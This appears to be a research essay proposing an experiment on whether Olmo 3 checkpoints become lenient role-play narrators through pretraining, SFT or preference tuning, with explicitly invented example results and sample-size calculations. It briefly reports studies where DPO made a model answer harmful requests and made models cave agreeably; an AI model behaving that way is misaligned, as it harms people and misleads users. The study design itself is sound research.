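The eight models got between 6.2% and 20.1% of events wrong, either by starting an event that shouldn't have happened or by giving it the wrong result. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the starting point for Wayfarer Large, had the highest rate. Models also updated the numbers incorrectly in 3.4% to 30.8% of cases, which could make an injury too slight, for example if a crossbow bolt hits the thief and her health stays the same. The best model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, completed 76.5% of rounds without either type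 of error. All eight models are now old, so newer ones may do considerably better.

Yu and colleagues don't report whether the errors favor success or failure. Suppose 50 of 100 events should succeed, and a narrator gets 12 results wrong. If it turns 10 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures, 58 events succeed and its leniency is 8 points. If it makes 6 errors in each direction, its leniency is zero, although its error rate is the same. Sorting the errors by direction would require only the logs of the games already played.

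## An experiment that could separate the explanations

A small research group could run the comparison missing from the published work by having the base and tuned checkpoints of one model narrate the same risky choices. The design below is a proposal, and its results are invented examples. It uses the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which runs on a single rented graphics processor. The *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists the base model and the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints trained from it, all under an open licence.

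The main comparison would use these four checkpoints of Instruct, the conversational version. Adding Think's SFT checkpoint, where Instruct's SFT started, would show which of the two rounds of SFT caused a change. Adding a checkpoint from before midtraining would help show whether any leniency in the base model came from the assistant-style text in its data.

### Scenes with stated odds

The group writes 80 situations in which somebody takes a risk, and tells each one in three genres. In one situation, a woman has to cross a frozen pond. In the survival horror version something is chasing her, in the cosy adventure she is fetching a neighbour's kite, and in the non-fiction version she is a hiker on a winter walk. All three texts state the same chance of getting across, so the genre is the main difference between them.

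Horror is usually harsh and cosy adventure usually mild, and testing the amplification account requires that contrast. The non-fiction version, a hiker's report, helps test the pretraining account. If a base model is lenient in fiction but gives the hiker realistic odds, it probably learned its leniency from stories. If it is equally lenient in all three versions, it is optimistic about people's plans more generally.

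Each checkpoint continues every scene ten times. The stated chance of success is 30% in three of the runs, 50% in four and 70% in three. Odds above and below 50% distinguish leniency from simply choosing the more likely outcome. Half the texts mention success first and half mention failure first, in case the order matters.

All three versions use the same layout, alternating short passages of narration with the person's actions. Each text ends just after she steps onto the ice. The earlier passages contain no other risky attempts, because a base model might copy their outcomes. The sampling temperature is 1.0 throughout.

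### Separating the template from the weights

Every checkpoint first continues the scenes as plain text, the only format that tests a base model fairly. The three tuned checkpoints then receive the same scenes inside their chat template, which gives seven combinations of checkpoint and format.

Suppose the base model lets the woman cross in 52% of its plain-text runs, and the DPO checkpoint lets her cross in 58% of its plain-text runs and 75% of its runs with the template. Training then accounts for 6 points in plain text, the format both models share, and the template adds another 17. A researcher who compared only 52% with 75% would attribute all 23 points to the change in the weights.

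Training would still explain part of the 17 points, because SFT and DPO taught the model how to respond inside a template. But the result would link most of the leniency to the assistant's role, and a developer could avoid much of it by prompting the narrator in plain text, without the template. Comparing the size of the template's effect at SFT, DPO and the final stage would show when the effect arose.

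Karouzos and colleagues separated the effects of format and weights in a similar way when they studied variety. They kept Olmo 3 Think from writing out its reasoning by pre-filling an empty reasoning section. Stories became slightly more varied, but the lost variety did not return at any stage. They concluded that the loss was in the weights, though leniency could easily behave differently.

### A die outside the model

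In another condition, a program rolls a die and adds the result to the text, for example "The ice breaks." The model narrates what follows but no longer controls the odds, so any remaining softening is in the severity of the consequences.

In Yu and colleagues' test of game narrators, each model announced the outcomes itself and could get them wrong before it started narrating. Rolling a die outside the model removes that source of error.

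The die also removes a bias from comparisons of severity. If a lenient checkpoint let people fail only in the deadliest scenes, while the base model let them fail in any scene, the lenient checkpoint's failures would look worse on average even though it is more lenient. When the program sets the results, every checkpoint narrates the same failures. Most of the rolls should therefore be failures, with some successes to check whether the model spoils good results as often as it softens bad ones.

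Some continuations will contradict the die by having the ice hold. The group should count these separately, because the model has changed the result rather than written a mild injury.

### What the coders record

After the first outcome, a script supplies three neutral moves, such as waiting or looking around. Every run then lasts long enough for a rescue, and no player argues for one. Coders who don't know which checkpoint wrote a text record four measures:

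- *Failure rate*: the share of finished runs in which the attempt fails. The group reports unfinished runs separately.
- *Severity*: a score from 0 to 4 for each failure, where 0 means that nothing is lost, 1 is lost time or property, 2 is a minor injury or brief captivity, 3 is lasting harm and 4 is death.
- *Reversal within three turns*: the consequence disappears through something that the player did not do and that nothing earlier in the text prepared.
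- *Forgiveness*: a character whom the player has wronged drops the matter within three turns and gets nothing in return. Only some of the situations, such as taking a boat without asking, can measure this.

The experiment needs to compare how often a checkpoint reverses failures with how often it reverses successes, because a model that fails to track earlier events reverses both. A checkpoint that reverses 20% of failures and 3% of successes is lenient, while one that reverses 20% of failures and 18% of successes is mostly unreliable.

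The stated odds provide a reference for the failure rate but not for the other measures. Human game masters could provide one for those by narrating a sample of the same fixed failures. Without their narrations, the experiment could show that severity drops from one checkpoint to the next, but not whether the base model was already too mild.

Bold type and tidy paragraphs reveal a chat model to the coders even when the file names are hidden. The group should strip the formatting to keep the coders blind, and ask them to guess the checkpoint to test whether this worked. If they guess much better than chance, their scores are less trustworthy.

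### How many runs it takes

Suppose one checkpoint lets attempts fail 50% of the time and another 60%. The number of runs needed to tell them apart is approximately:

runs per checkpoint = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). With failure rates of 0.5 and 0.6, each checkpoint needs about 385 independent runs.

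Ten runs of one scene aren't independent, because some scenes are deadlier than others. The usual correction multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scene and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scene. With ten runs per scene and a ρ of 0.1, the number needed rises to about 730. The 80 situations provide 800 runs per genre for each combination of checkpoint and format. The estimate of 730 is probably higher than necessary, since all checkpoints continue the same scenes and some of the differences between scenes cancel out.

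Adding scenes helps more than adding runs. With only 20 scenes and the same correlation, even an unlimited number of runs would give only as much precision as 200 independent runs. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) handled this problem well in a study of harmful answers in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. They drew 100 responses to each of 120 prompts and calculated their margin of error by resampling the prompts.

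Testing amplification means comparing genres, which can take more data. Detecting that success rose by 10 points more in cosy scenes than in horror takes about twice as many runs per genre as the basic comparison. If success rises by 10 points in one genre and falls by 10 in the other, as the account predicts, the test needs about half as many runs per genre as the basic comparison.

Running seven combinations in three genres 800 times each would produce 16,800 texts, not counting the die condition. At a minute each, coding them would take 280 hours, so a language model would have to code most of them while people check a sample. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgments about the stance of an answer and agreed with 92%. If a judge mistook 8% of failures for successes and 8% of successes for failures, a true gap of 10 points would measure as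 8.4, and the required number of independent runs would rise from 385 to about 550. A judge that misreads rambling base-model text more often than polished text would distort the results more, so people should check a sample from every checkpoint.

With four measures, three genres and seven combinations, some differences will look striking by chance. The group should name its main test in advance, preferably the failure rate in plain text. Shi and colleagues fixed their pass criteria, analysis code and forecasts before their main runs, so they could report that one result had missed its margin.

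### Predictions of the four accounts

| Account | Base model | After SFT | After DPO or RL | Pattern across genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Already lenient | Little change | Little change | Depends on how people write each genre |
| Demonstration | Close to the odds | Leniency first appears | Little change | Milder in most genres |
| Preference | Close to the odds | Little change | Leniency first appears | Milder in all genres, including horror |
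| Amplification | Leans mild or harsh, depending on genre | Lean may grow | Lean may grow | Mild genres get milder, harsh ones harsher |

The closest precedent supports the demonstration row. Bhatia and colleagues tracked the opinions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models expressed during training and found that SFT largely set them. Models trained on WildChat became more neutral, while those trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, became more supportive of the positions in the questions. Preference tuning on two popular datasets then changed little, apparently because the preferred and rejected responses expressed nearly the same values. However, the study measured opinions on topics such as immigration, so its findings may not apply to role-play events such as ice breaking.

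The table is organized by type of training, and the order of these types can vary between models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models in which three sizes went through SFT after reinforcement learning. In those models, leniency that first appeared after SFT, the last stage, would support the demonstration account.

#### Mixed results

Real results will probably match more than one row. Suppose that when the odds of success are 50%, people succeed in 60% of cosy scenes and 40% of horror scenes with the SFT checkpoint, and in 80% of cosy scenes and 55% of horror scenes with the DPO checkpoint. Outcomes are milder in both genres after DPO, so amplification can't be the whole explanation, but the success rate rose more in cosy scenes.

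Log-odds separate the two effects better than percentages do. A bonus that adds 1 to the log-odds of success raises a 50% rate to 73%, but a 90% rate only to 96%, so in percentages the same bonus looks much smaller in a genre that is already mild. In the example, the log-odds rose by 0.98 in cosy scenes and 0.61 in horror. The average, about 0.79, is the shift towards success that both genres share, as the preference account predicts. The gap between the genres also grew by 46%, as a bias towards familiar outcomes would predict.

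The four measures may also support different explanations. If the base model already grants too many successes but forgiveness first rises at the DPO stage, pretraining would explain why locks open too easily, and preference tuning would explain why guards are too lenient.

A jump in softening at the DPO stage could come from raters preferring softened consequences. But it could also come from the kind of distortion that Shi and colleagues found with a truthful judge, or from an agreeable style in the model that wrote many of the preferred responses in Olmo 3's DPO data.

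The experiment may also find no leniency at any checkpoint, because stating the odds could itself make a narrator stricter. Players rarely see such odds in an ordinary game, so the group should include some scenes without them and compare the models' continuations with human continuations of the same scenes.

### Swapping the labels

Comparing published checkpoints shows when leniency appears, but each training stage changes many things at once. To test whether preferences about consequences can cause leniency, the group would have to train models that differ only in those preferences.

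The experiment would train three models with DPO from the same SFT checkpoint. The training data would combine ordinary preference data with several thousand pairs of endings, one harsh and one forgiving, for scenes outside the test set. The forgiving endings would be labeled as better in the first run, the harsh endings in the second, and a random choice from each pair in the third. Since the scenes, texts and settings would be identical, any difference between the first two models beyond chance variation between runs must come from the labels. Repeating each run with another random seed would show how large that variation is.

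Training on random labels shows how much the narrator changes through further training alone. Shi and colleagues ran a comparable control by training their model on its own predictions, which gave it nothing to learn. The model still became slightly less accurate at deciding when the robot should push.

Two studies give reasons to keep the swap narrow. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that DPO models quickly got worse at telling good responses from bad as the share of reversed labels grew. If the group reversed every label in the dataset, it might produce a worse model, whose characters fail because the story makes no sense. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that training outcomes depend most on the quality of the preferred responses. The two endings should therefore be equally well written, as in the matched pairs for testing reward models. Otherwise, the swap would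 change the quality of the preferred responses as well as which ending is preferred.

Bhatia and colleagues ran such a swap with opinions. For each of 9,453 prompts, they had a model write one answer for and one against a position, then trained on the same pairs with either side labelled as preferred. DPO strongly reinforced stances the SFT model already favoured, but moved the model only partway towards opposing ones. In role-play, if forgiving labels moved the narrator much further than harsh ones, the starting checkpoint probably already leaned towards mercy.

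With PPO, an older method that uses a separate reward model, the opinions barely moved in either direction. The researchers attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a smaller penalty allowed larger changes. A failed swap under a heavy penalty would therefore be weak evidence against the preference-tuning explanation.

#### From artificial pairs to real ones

A successful swap would show that preferences can make a narrator lenient, but Olmo 3's actual preference data may contain no such preferences. An easy first step is to search the data for fiction and count how often the preferred response has the milder outcome. The group could then remove the pairs that favor milder outcomes, or reverse their labels, and retrain.

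Xiao and Aranguri did this for a different fault in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model answered about 7% of harmful requests that came with a harmless instruction such as a word limit, while the SFT checkpoint answered almost none. They ranked all 378,341 preference pairs by how closely each pair's effect on the model's internal activity resembled the change in behaviour. Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs reduced the harmful answers by about 62%, and reversing those pairs' labels instead reduced them by 78%.

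Preference data can also change fiction in ways that nobody thinks to test. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, traced changes in Olmo to its preference data. Preference tuning had made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. A shift towards writing more merciful guards could also go unnoticed.

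If the leniency persisted after the group removed the mild pairs, DPO could still be responsible, as with the caving that Blank and colleagues studied. The group would then have to vary which models wrote the responses as well as which endings were preferred.

The demonstration account needs its own test, which would compare SFT on harsh examples with SFT on mild ones, starting from the same base model. Removing suspect examples from the existing data may not be enough. Rosser and Lee scored training examples for Olmo 3 7B by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained using a form of SFT that takes less compute. Most behaviours other than refusal survived. A habit that thousands of examples each teach slightly would be hard to remove this way, so adding harsh examples is a better test than deleting mild ones.

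Smaller models would make a trial run cheaper. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents five open base models, released in November 2026, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 says researchers can try different training recipes starting from the models' intermediate checkpoints. The group could therefore test the pretraining account causally by training one copy of a checkpoint on stories where risks usually succeed and another on stories where they usually fail. The smallest models may not write scenes coherent enough to code, so the group should check this before paying for any retraining.
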